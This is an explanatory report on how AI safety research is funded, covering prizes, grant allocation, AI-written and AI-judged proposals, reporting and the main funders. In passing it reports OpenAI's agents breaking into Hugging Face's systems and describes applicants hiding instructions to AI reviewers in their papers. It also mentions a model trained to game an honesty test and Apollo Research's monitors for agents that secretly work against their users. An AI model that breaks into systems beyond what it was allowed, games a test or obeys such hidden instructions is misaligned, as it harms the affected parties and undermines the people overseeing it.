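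A prize pays for results instead of plans, so the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed. SFF is offering $5 million to $20 million for starting a system in which frontier developers inspect each other for security risks before releasing models. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, has paid $75,000 in prizes for work that already existed. Such prizes save researchers from writing proposals that get rejected, but they favour those who can afford to work first and be paid later.

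Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied a century of prizes for farm machinery at British agricultural shows. The prizes attracted more entries and appeared to encourage patents in the chosen fields, and medals seemed to matter more than cash. Judges could watch a plough working in a field, but rules for an AI honesty prize would be harder to write, since an entrant might win by training a model to pass the judges' test rather than to be honest.

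### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method

In its main rounds, SFF asks several evaluators how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. For example, the first $100,000 might let a group hire a badly needed researcher, while the fifth $100,000 might only pay for a nicer office. A program then simulates the evaluators taking turns to give away small amounts. On each turn, the evaluator gives to the organisation where they think the money would do the most good, given what each organisation has already received from all the evaluators.

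Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have £20,000 each and spend it £10,000 at a time. The table shows how much each evaluator values an extra pound for each of three projects.

| Project | Ana: first £10,000 | Ana: second £10,000 | Ben: first £10,000 | Ben: second £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Ana starts with project A and Ben with project B. On her second turn, Ana chooses A again, because she values its next pound at 8 and the first pound for C at 7. Ben then chooses C rather than giving B more. Project A ends up with £20,000, and B and C with £10,000 each. A panel that averaged the two sets of values would have given C £20,000 and the others £10,000 each.

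The method therefore favours projects that one evaluator loves over projects that everyone quite likes. This is a reasonable way to use disagreement, because a panel that averages scores may reject the unusual ideas that a neglected field needs. The donors also state how much they value extra spending by each evaluator, which determines how much money that evaluator controls. Assessing the value of extra money is more useful than assessing the quality of a proposal, since an excellent organisation may have little use for more money.

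The weakness is that one enthusiast can fund a project that others think harmful. In the example, A received the most money even though Ben considered it worthless, and it would have received the same if he had thought it dangerous. SFF ran into a version of this problem in 2026, when it asked a group of outside organisations for advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted that the consultation had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions".

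That round produced recommendations for 115 grants totaling $63.13 million, more than twice the upper end of SFF's estimate. The published results list $10.4 million of this under a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose name suggests an average of the evaluators' views. If so, SFF now combines some averaging with its usual reliance on individual evaluators' enthusiasm, though nobody has shown that either approach picks better research.

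A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, uses a similar process with shorter applications and aims to hold monthly rounds. It also imports applications already submitted to some other AI safety funders. Sharing applications could save more time than any change to the scoring, because a team that would have written four proposals can write one. But if all the funders then rely on the same evaluators, a team those evaluators misjudge has no other funder to try.

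### Applications written by AI

AI models can now write a convincing proposal in minutes. This makes applying easier for researchers who are short of time or write poorly in English, but it can overwhelm reviewers. In September 2025, the NIH limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, automatically filters out applications to its programme for new organisations if they appear AI-generated. Such filters can mistakenly reject a good idea because of its prose.

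Competitions can remain just as wasteful when proposals become cheaper to write. In the contest with ten researchers, suppose AI halves the cost of producing a proposal of any given quality. Each researcher still does best by spending £9,000, and now produces a proposal twice as polished. Their chances of winning are unchanged, the total cost is still £90,000, and the reviewers have more to read.

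Polished writing also becomes a worse guide to quality when AI models write proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals by six AI models with research that people published later. Experts who did not know which was which rated the AI proposals closest to the human work on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Published papers are a demanding comparison, since most human proposals never lead to one, but a reviewer who skims for clear writing is still likely to overrate AI proposals. Funders can give more weight to applicants' earlier results or talk to applicants directly. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme, asks for only one to three pages and a CV, and aims to reply within 21 days with a decision or an invitation to a call.

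### Can AI judge the proposals?

If reviewers are slow and inconsistent, a funder might use an AI model to choose between proposals. Baig and colleagues tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, keeping only pairs in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with those choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the other models' rates were too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from guessing.

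With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. The human figure of 77 per cent also overstates how reliable a panel is, because the filtering removed the cases on which people disagree most. The same researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time on the unfiltered pairs. A model that scored 60 per cent on the clear cases is still a poor substitute for a panel.

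Fable 5 chose correctly in 69 per cent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions, which implies it was right in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The models overrated proposals that closely followed the question, even though their instructions told them not to focus on this. This is a serious fault in a grant competition, where every applicant answers the same call and could exploit the bias by repeating the call's wording. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

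A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to think. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more computing power for reasoning, so a better-equipped model might score higher still.

Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reported a rerun in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, in which two newer models scored near chance and one below it. General ability evidently does not guarantee agreement with safety researchers. The models may sometimes see merits that the researchers missed, but the test cannot show this because it uses the researchers'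 opinions as its answer key. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but it also relies on reviewers' scores for the soundness of the method.

Skill at planning experiments is easier to test, because someone can run the experiment and measure the result. *TasteVal* (2026) gives AI models experiment-planning tasks and compares their attempts with the best attempt by a human expert. The 24 experts each had 4 to 16 hours to study the field beforehand, far longer than the researchers in TASTE had for a proposal. Choosing which safety problem matters most is a different task, because the answer may depend on AI systems that do not exist yet.

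A funder can still use AI for tasks whose results are easier to check, such as confirming eligibility, spotting missing budget items and finding similar earlier projects. Some disagreements in the TASTE discussions arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and a funder could use a model to catch such errors before the reviewers give their final scores. The funder would need to guard against applicants who hide instructions to AI reviewers in their documents. Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, found such instructions in 17 research papers in 2025. Proposals also contain unpublished ideas, and the NIH forbids its reviewers to put proposals into generative AI tools because it cannot be sure where the text will end up.

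## What grant holders and funders report

For years after a grant is awarded, researchers report their progress to the funder, the funder tells the public who received money, and occasionally an outsider reviews the whole programme. A funder may do some of these better than others. UKRI knows a great deal about what its researchers publish, while some AI safety funders have never published a full list of their grants.

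### What researchers tell the funder

During a project, funders mainly want to know whether the work is on schedule and how the money is being spent. Results take longer to appear. According to UKRI's *Reporting your project’s outcomes*, grant holders report their results every year until at least five years after the project ends, and UKRI can withdraw funding from those who don't.

Researchers fill in different fields for each type of result. For a publication, UKRI needs the type, title, first author, journal and date. For a collaboration, it needs the partner's name, the type of organisation, the start date and whether the work is continuing. Researchers also report patents, software, datasets, new companies, further funding and any influence on public policy. UKRI puts almost all of this in Gateway to Research, a free public database.

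In 2025, UKRI planned to require reports on 27,000 awards worth £20 billion, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a notice to possible suppliers of a new reporting system. UKRI uses the data to show the government what the money produced, to monitor projects and to learn which kinds of funding work. The data is least suited to that last purpose, partly because researchers can attribute one paper to several grants. Anyone who adds up the papers from three grants may count the same one three times. The researchers who write the entries will also probably want another grant, so they may have a reason to make their results look better.

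Researchers submit their reports through Researchfish, a website that academics have long criticised as hard to use, according to Times Higher Education's *Impact tracking tool Researchfish to be closed down next year* (2026). Elsevier, the publisher that owns Researchfish, will close it on 31 July 2027 and delete the data, though funders can keep using what researchers have already reported to them (Researchfish). UKRI and other funders have not yet announced a replacement, according to Dementia Researcher's *Researchfish Closure*. The larger gambling research projects start in September 2027, after Researchfish closes, so their reporting system is not yet known.

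Harrison and Demes, in *After Researchfish*, propose that researchers name the grant when they deposit a paper in an open database, so that the funder can collect the link automatically. Progress reports and sensitive results would stay in the funder's files. Harrison and Demes work for two such databases, so they have a stake in the idea. But it would spare researchers from typing the same details every year. It would probably work less well for AI safety, where researchers often publish their findings as blog posts or code.

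### What funders tell the public

Most grant databases contain similar information, but they are hard to combine if each funder arranges it differently. The British charity 360Giving maintains a common format, which the UK government lists as an open standard in *Data standard for grant making*. Its *Reference* lists ten required fields: the grant's identifier, title, description, currency, amount and award date, and a name and identifier for both the funder and the recipient. The identifiers matter because two funders may spell the same university's name differently. If the recipient is an individual, the funder is expected to leave out anything that would identify them.

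Optional fields record the amount the applicant asked for, the amount paid so far, whether there was an open call, and whether the recipient will pass the money on to others. The last field would be useful in AI safety, where the same dollar can appear in the accounts of two or three funders.

The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* contains this record of an AI safety grant:

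| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Funder | Packard Foundation |
| Recipient | SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute |
| Year | 2026 |
| Term | 12 months |
| Amount | $150,000 |
| Funding area | Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance |
| Purpose | Core support for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from different countries work on reducing risks from AI |

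A 360Giving record would add the identifiers and the full date of the award. Neither format requires the funder to explain its decision or describe the results. The foundation gave $300,000 for the same dialogues in 2025, so its support halved, but a reader cannot tell whether the foundation was disappointed, the organisers had found other donors, or everyone had planned the reduction from the start.

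### Explaining the decision

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Its managers used to publish payout reports explaining why they had made each grant. EA Funds thought the reports were excellent but too slow, and wanted the managers to spend their time evaluating applications. It introduced a public database that gives only the fund, the recipient, the amount and a summary of the project. The last full payout report covers the period up to March 2024.

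Writing the explanations took little staff time relative to the money granted. At three hours each, explaining 150 grants a year would take 450 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. But that was a lot of time for the LTFF. Its former head explains in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund relied on people who spent most of their time on other work, such as research or running organisations.

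Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to publish quarterly reports with totals by subject and size, an assessment of impact, and explanations of a representative sample of grants. The first report is due before the end of 2026. Explaining a sample is a sensible compromise, especially if the fund picks it at random, since managers would prefer to write about their successes.

Coefficient Giving published a short summary of most grants from 2012 to mid-2025, but now publishes mainly database entries, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Before that change, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it had already cited the time it takes to explain its reasoning clearly, in *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. Without a summary, an entry can be hard to interpret. For example, an entry in Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists $2,995,207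 for "General Support".

Coefficient Giving has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. These changes save time, but they leave fewer people inside the organisation checking each decision and give outsiders less information to check it with. A funder short of time can reasonably leave a $20,000 grant unexplained, but it should still explain a grant of $160 million.

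### Grants missing from the record

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in August 2026 alone, according to its September announcement, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund reported that, by mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public database showed $240.6 million for 2026 in its main AI fund and $46.3 million in a fund for catastrophic risks. The combined $286.9 million for the year was less than the August commitments.

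Manifund identified three large grants that were missing:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment;
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy;
- $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

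They add up to at least $240 million, about as much as the main AI fund's entire listed total for 2026.

The figures for 2025 are harder to compare. Coefficient Giving announced $351 million, and the database shows $324.3 million for the main AI fund. Adding the catastrophic risks fund brings the total to $409.3 million, but that fund isn't only for AI. Totals in the database also change retrospectively. The catastrophic risks fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, perhaps because Coefficient Giving moved some grants to another year or category.

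Coefficient Giving says that entries usually appear within a few months, that it sometimes waits for the recipient to make an announcement, and that in rare cases it leaves out a grant because publicity could endanger the recipient or make the work much less effective. It named the three missing grants itself, so it was not keeping them secret, and delay probably explains their absence. It had only recently recommended the Redwood grant when it described it in September, although it had announced the Resolution grant in July.

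Even an up-to-date entry of $160 million for Resolution would be slightly misleading. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the organisation needs. 360Giving's separate fields for the amounts awarded and paid would help to show the difference.

Other funders publish less. The table shows the position on 1 November 2026 and is based mostly on Manifund's survey. The entry for the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and philanthropists set up, comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

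| Funder | What it has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | A statement in June that it was finalising over $130 million in grants for AI resilience | A list of those grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donors' money for urgent projects | The number of grants since 2023 (over 150), and details of those made through Manifund, which came to $1.75 million in 2025 | Most of its grants; Manifund estimates that it gave $15 million in 2025 |
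| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | The number of organisations its AI fund supported in its first nine months (18) | The fund's total spending |
| AI Safety Fund | The names and projects of 11 recipients, and a total of more than $5 million | The size of each grant |
| Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation | The terms of three AI safety competitions in 2026 | The winners, although decisions in two of them were due in the summer |

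This also happens outside AI. Kavate (2024), in *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?*, found that almost all major older foundations have a grants database, while many of the biggest individual donors don't. Funders can clearly publish more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its recommended grants, and Manifund makes every project on its platform public. Private donors can reasonably decide how much to disclose about their own money. But a levy takes money from companies by law, so its managers should have to publish at least the ten 360Giving fields within a fixed time after signing each contract.

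### Why reports rarely show whether a grant worked

Outside evaluators can read the research and question the people who use it, as the reviewers of Finland's nuclear programmes did. AI safety funds get less of this scrutiny. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on its judgement. The LTFF later closed, before anyone could know whether its last grants had worked, and Giving What We Can says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that it has not yet evaluated the successor. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it adds that it approached eight candidates for evaluation in this area in 2026 but completed fewer evaluations than it had wanted.

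A project may take three years, its main paper another year, and a company may not use the method until some time after that. The funder has to decide whether to renew the grant before then, so it counts whatever is already available, usually papers. A funder that rewards papers will get more of them, partly because researchers can divide one finding into three articles. In AI safety, a single demonstration that a popular safety test doesn't work could be worth more than 50 papers that use the test.

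Even a perfect measure of results would not show additionality, meaning the research that would not have happened without the grant. Suppose the winners of a competition each produce eight good papers in five years, and the losers each produce five. The grants did not necessarily cause the difference, because the winners may have been better researchers to begin with. A fairer comparison uses only applicants who narrowly won or narrowly lost, because reviewers are inconsistent and chance plays a large part in which of these applicants win.

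The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made this comparison for standard NIH research grants in a 2011 study. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They suggested that many of the unsuccessful applicants had found money elsewhere. If so, the study shows that one more grant makes little difference to the output of researchers who have other funders, which would not mean that medical research funding achieves little. The study did not measure the quality of the additional papers.

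The same could now be true of established AI safety groups, as more funders compete to support them. It is less likely to be true of a newcomer with an unusual idea and no contacts. A funder could find out by following its rejected applicants. The Alignment Project, for example, could ask its 60 winners and the 41 shortlisted teams it turned down whether, two years later, they had carried out the proposed research and who had paid for it. With groups this small, though, a difference of up to about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so several funders would need to pool their results. Funders that award grants by partial lottery have a better comparison group, because the losers in the draw differ from the winners only by luck.

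UKRI's database is not enough to answer this question, because only grant holders have to report. The simplest remedy is to ask applicants, when they apply, for permission to contact them later and look up their publications, whether or not they win a grant.

### What reporting costs

In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American research institutions and government agencies, researchers with federal grants estimated that administration took up 44 per cent of their research time. This included preparing proposals, managing budgets, hiring staff and complying with safety and ethics rules, so reporting was only part of it. People annoyed by paperwork may be more likely to answer a survey about it, but even a much lower figure would mean funders pay for a lot of administration.

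UKRI's 2025 round of required reports involved 17,000 researchers. If each spent half a day on them, that would total 8,500 days, or almost 40 working years, every year. UKRI has been cutting questions to reduce the burden. From 2026, for example, its guidance no longer requires researchers to list their prizes or the facilities they used. For small grants, a funder could go further and ask for only one paragraph and a link to the results, since it makes little sense to require a ten-page report for $5,000 awarded on the basis of a 15-minute form.

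Reporting can also change the research. Researchers who have to show progress every few months have a reason to promise work that is almost certain to succeed or is already done. In 2011, the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared NIH-funded scientists with similarly accomplished ones supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives longer grants and tolerates early failure. The institute's scientists produced more very heavily cited papers, but also more that attracted little attention. The institute selects people it expects to do exceptional work, so its grant terms may not explain the whole difference. The result still supports asking researchers what they tried and learned, instead of whether they delivered exactly what they promised.

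The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few big successes to make up for the rest. If that is right, a quarterly report full of successes should make donors suspicious.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some AI safety research produces results that could help an attacker. One of the AI Safety Fund's projects tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. A full account of such a test might show an attacker how to cause that harm. But if researchers can't tell anyone what they found, the developer can't fix the problem, and the public can't check whether the money was well spent.

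A funder should decide in advance how to handle such results. In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked two teams to omit from their papers key details of how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials wanted to share the details with the scientists and health agencies that needed them, but had no practical way to do so. The board later supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012 with their methods included.

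A workable system would split each grant report into public and restricted parts. The public part would give the recipient, amount, dates and general subject, and disclose that a restricted part exists. The restricted part would contain the methods and full results. The funder would store it securely, log who read it, and show it only to named people with a reason to see it, such as the affected developer's security team, a government safety institute and two or three independent reviewers. The reviewers would then approve a public summary of what the researchers tested, how serious the problem was and whether anyone had fixed it.

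The restriction should also have an end date. Computer security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the same limit could work for a weakness that a developer can repair. But a finding about biological weapons stays dangerous however long the funder waits, so reviewers would have to reconsider those cases every year or so instead.

The main risk of secrecy is that people will use it to hide results that are merely embarrassing. The developer whose model failed the test should therefore be able to explain why a detail is dangerous, but should not decide whether it stays secret. Researchers should be able to appeal to someone outside the funder. The funder should also publish the number and total value of its restricted grants each year, much as the Transformative AI Fund plans to include private grants in its totals. Outsiders could then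 notice if the restricted share rose from, for example, 2 per cent to 30 per cent, and ask why.

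## Who pays for AI safety research today

Philanthropists provide most of the AI safety funding that outsiders can count. They committed about $500 million in 2025 and could commit up to $1.85 billion in 2026. The government institutes with known budgets have roughly $100 million a year between them. AI companies may spend more on their own safety work than either philanthropists or these institutes do, but outsiders don't know how much.

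### Philanthropy

The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures for its giving and Manifund's estimates, as of 1 November 2026, for everyone else.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Main doubt about the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Some grants will be paid over several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
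| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target from a page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation | $30 million | Up to $100 million | Includes other causes, such as animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden | Unknown | $100 million | A target from a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Includes some other causes |
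| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | No published list of grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Manifund's own database suggests $25 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | A guess, since the winners of its 2026 competitions are unknown |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Partly projected from the year so far |
| Total | About $510 million | About $1.85 billion | |

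The 2026 total is probably too high because it counts some money twice, such as Coefficient Giving grants that BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, passes on to others. Coefficient Giving and SFF account for about $1.06 billion of the total, and most of the rest is targets and estimates.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024, so its giving has grown about sixfold in two years. These figures cover security and "fieldbuilding", such as training courses and events, as well as research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety alone in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. Technical research therefore received less than half of the $351 million.

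Commitments also differ from annual spending because a single grant can cover several years. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Together they add $138 million to commitments but pay for about $58 million of work a year.

Even funders find it hard to predict how much they will give. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because starting new organisations takes a lot of staff time. By September, its AI giving was on course to almost triple.

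Totals over longer periods are even rougher. In August 2026, *Announcing Trace* introduced a Manifund database of AI safety funding since 2003, which then totaled $2.8 billion. By November the total was $3.5 billion, probably because Manifund had added old grants as well as new ones. The database includes guesses for funders that don't report their giving, and Manifund warns that an AI assigned most of the subject labels and may have got some wrong.

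### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving provided about 69 per cent of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors gave a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes that year. If its AI grants had the same mix of donors, Moskovitz and Tuna provided more than half of the 2025 total for AI safety.

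Moskovitz also gives through other funders. SFF used to distribute only the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but in its 2026 main round Tallinn is contributing $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Both are also backing the first round of Lightcone Commons.

A research group can therefore have a long list of funders and still depend on a few people. FAR.AI is a non-profit that studies weaknesses in AI systems. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes its backers as diverse and names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. But Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn also gave to the AI Safety Fund, and Coefficient Giving has supported the Georgetown centre.

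When one funder is this large, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admitted in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been slow to notice that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of this work in the meantime, but that fund is a small fraction of Coefficient Giving's size. Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding, including some to conservative groups working on AI policy.

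### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

Moskovitz and Tallinn made their first fortunes elsewhere, but both were early investors in Anthropic. The newest large donors are much more closely tied to AI companies. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). It gave only $41 million to all causes that year. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026).

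Only part of that is for AI safety. In June the foundation was finalising over $130 million in AI resilience grants. Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and runs the programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the grants cover defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of the models themselves. He did not say how much each area would get.

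Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic went public in November and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). At that price the pledges would be worth about $170 billion, or somewhat less if new shares have diluted the founders' stakes. The founders may take decades to give the money away, and much of it may go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health or politics.

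TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that money for scrutinising AI companies will now rise and fall with their share prices. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, to investigate. Redwood depends on philanthropy, and TNW worries that a fall in AI shares would cut funding for such work when it was most needed.

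This is less of a problem if the whole industry shrinks, because companies would then probably train fewer dangerous models. It is more serious if shares fall because of an accident, since demand for independent research would then be highest. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million for AI resilience is currently about 0.15 per cent of its holdings, so the foundation could keep up that spending after a crash, provided that it could still sell shares.

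Donors may also avoid funding research that could reduce the value of their own shares. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and Astralis takes none from major AI companies or their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. Transformer found no published policy on donations from AI company staff at FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Transformer has a stake in the subject, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder. When Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in AI safety companies, they now normally donate the shares to a malaria charity so that they don't profit from the policies they fund.

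### Governments

Britain spends the most of any government with a dedicated AI safety institute. The UK AI Security Institute's budget was about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year in 2025. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and can receive up to $10 million in fiscal 2026. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute C$50 million over five years, about US$7 million a year.

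These budgets also pay for testing companies' models and advising ministers, so only some of the money goes to research. The UK institute runs the Alignment Project, but companies and philanthropists provide part of the project's funding.

The European Union's AI Office is mainly a regulator. It was due to gain binding enforcement powers over the most advanced AI in August 2026, according to Founders Pledge, which advises donors. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Most of that work supports enforcement of the law.

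Governments also fund AI safety through their ordinary science budgets, which makes the total hard to establish. In the United States, for example, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a programme called AI Forge with help from CAISI. It offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Seven awards of that size would cost more than CAISI's maximum budget.

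Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Faivre and Cen note that governments find it hard to compete with companies for AI experts, and suggest that a tax on AI could provide steady funding for oversight.

### What companies spend on their own safety work

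AI companies employ many of the leading safety researchers, give them access to unreleased models and let them run experiments that few universities could afford. Zaremba writes that companies invest "substantial resources" in the safety of their models, but gives no figure.

A published figure for safety spending would be of little use without an agreed definition of the term. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, including $50 million on a team that studies how models work and whether they are dangerous, $250 million on training models to refuse harmful requests and follow instructions, and $200 million on protecting its systems from hackers. It could justify reporting that it spends 0.5 per cent of its budget on safety by counting only the first item, 3 per cent by counting the first two, or 5 per cent by counting all three.

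American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs, but not how much of that went to safety. Engineers may split their day between a product and a safety test, and the same chips can run both. To measure safety spending, an auditor would need staff records, computing logs and a fixed rule for dividing shared costs. Without these, nobody can check whether a company has kept a promise to reserve a share of its budget or compute for safety.

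Counting a company's papers shows little about what it spent on safety research, so it is a poor substitute for financial accounts. A company can publish 20 inexpensive studies and keep the results of one very expensive test to itself.

Companies' gifts to outside researchers are easier to see, but they can be hard to value. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, has promised $5 million for safety research. The chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That would be a large contribution, averaging $50 million a year, but the gift may cost Nvidia much less than its stated value.

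### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the closest AI companies have come to a voluntary levy. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations also contributed, bringing the total to more than $10 million. The Forum has not said how much each donor gave. Even if the four companies had paid the whole $10 million in equal shares, each would have given $2.5 million.

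An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. In late 2024 it called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the testing of AI agents and AI-generated content. More than 100 applied, and 11 won a total of more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. That is about 1.5 per cent of the $30 million that FAR.AI, one of the winners, raised from all its funders in 2025.

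Many of the projects measured how dangerous AI could be if misused. Morgan State University compared how well people carried out cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools, and the University of Illinois tested AI agents that can operate a computer. Others looked for defences. The California Institute of Technology worked on detecting dangerous proteins that AI had designed to imitate known ones, and Apollo Research built monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users. Developers could use much of this research themselves, as coal producers use ACARP's, but outsiders would benefit too.

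Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund, which removed a layer of separation between the companies and the researchers they were paying. In its latest announcement, which Manifund dates to December 2025, the Forum said it would spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles. Manifund has found no new grants since and says the fund appears to be winding down, though the Forum has not said so.

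The AI Safety Fund was tiny by its donors' standards. OpenAI, one of the four companies, had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, not counting the shares it gave its staff. That is $9.5 million an hour, so OpenAI spent the equivalent of the whole fund in a little over an hour. If it had paid 0.7 per cent of its revenue, the share that Britain's levy takes from gambling companies, it would have contributed $70 million that quarter.

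The comparison is slightly unfair, because the companies also fund in-house research and give to the Alignment Project, and because OpenAI was much smaller in 2023. But OpenAI's growth since then makes the lack of any announced top-up more striking. Unlike a voluntary fund, which grows only if its members add to it, a levy on revenue would have grown with the companies.

The four companies created a fund despite the incentive to free-ride, but the fund was small, perhaps because most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to other people.

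### Is more money still needed?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reducing climate risk in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as to AI safety and security in 2024. It also argued that new donors could do more good per dollar than Good Ventures. Many organisations want most of their money to come from sources other than Good Ventures, so a dollar from a new donor can let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving estimated that the best opportunities for new donors were two to five times as valuable as Good Ventures' least valuable AI safety grants. It has an interest in that conclusion because it advises donors and wants to attract more of them.

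The climate comparison is out of date. If climate giving has stayed the same and AI safety receives $1.85 billion in 2026, the ratio of climate giving to AI safety funding has fallen to between five and eight. The original ratio also implies that AI safety received $450 million to $750 million in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with about $510 million in 2025, after a year of rapid growth. Coefficient Giving may have counted more kinds of work as AI safety. The ratio also cannot show how much funding AI safety needs, because climate change is a different problem with different solutions.

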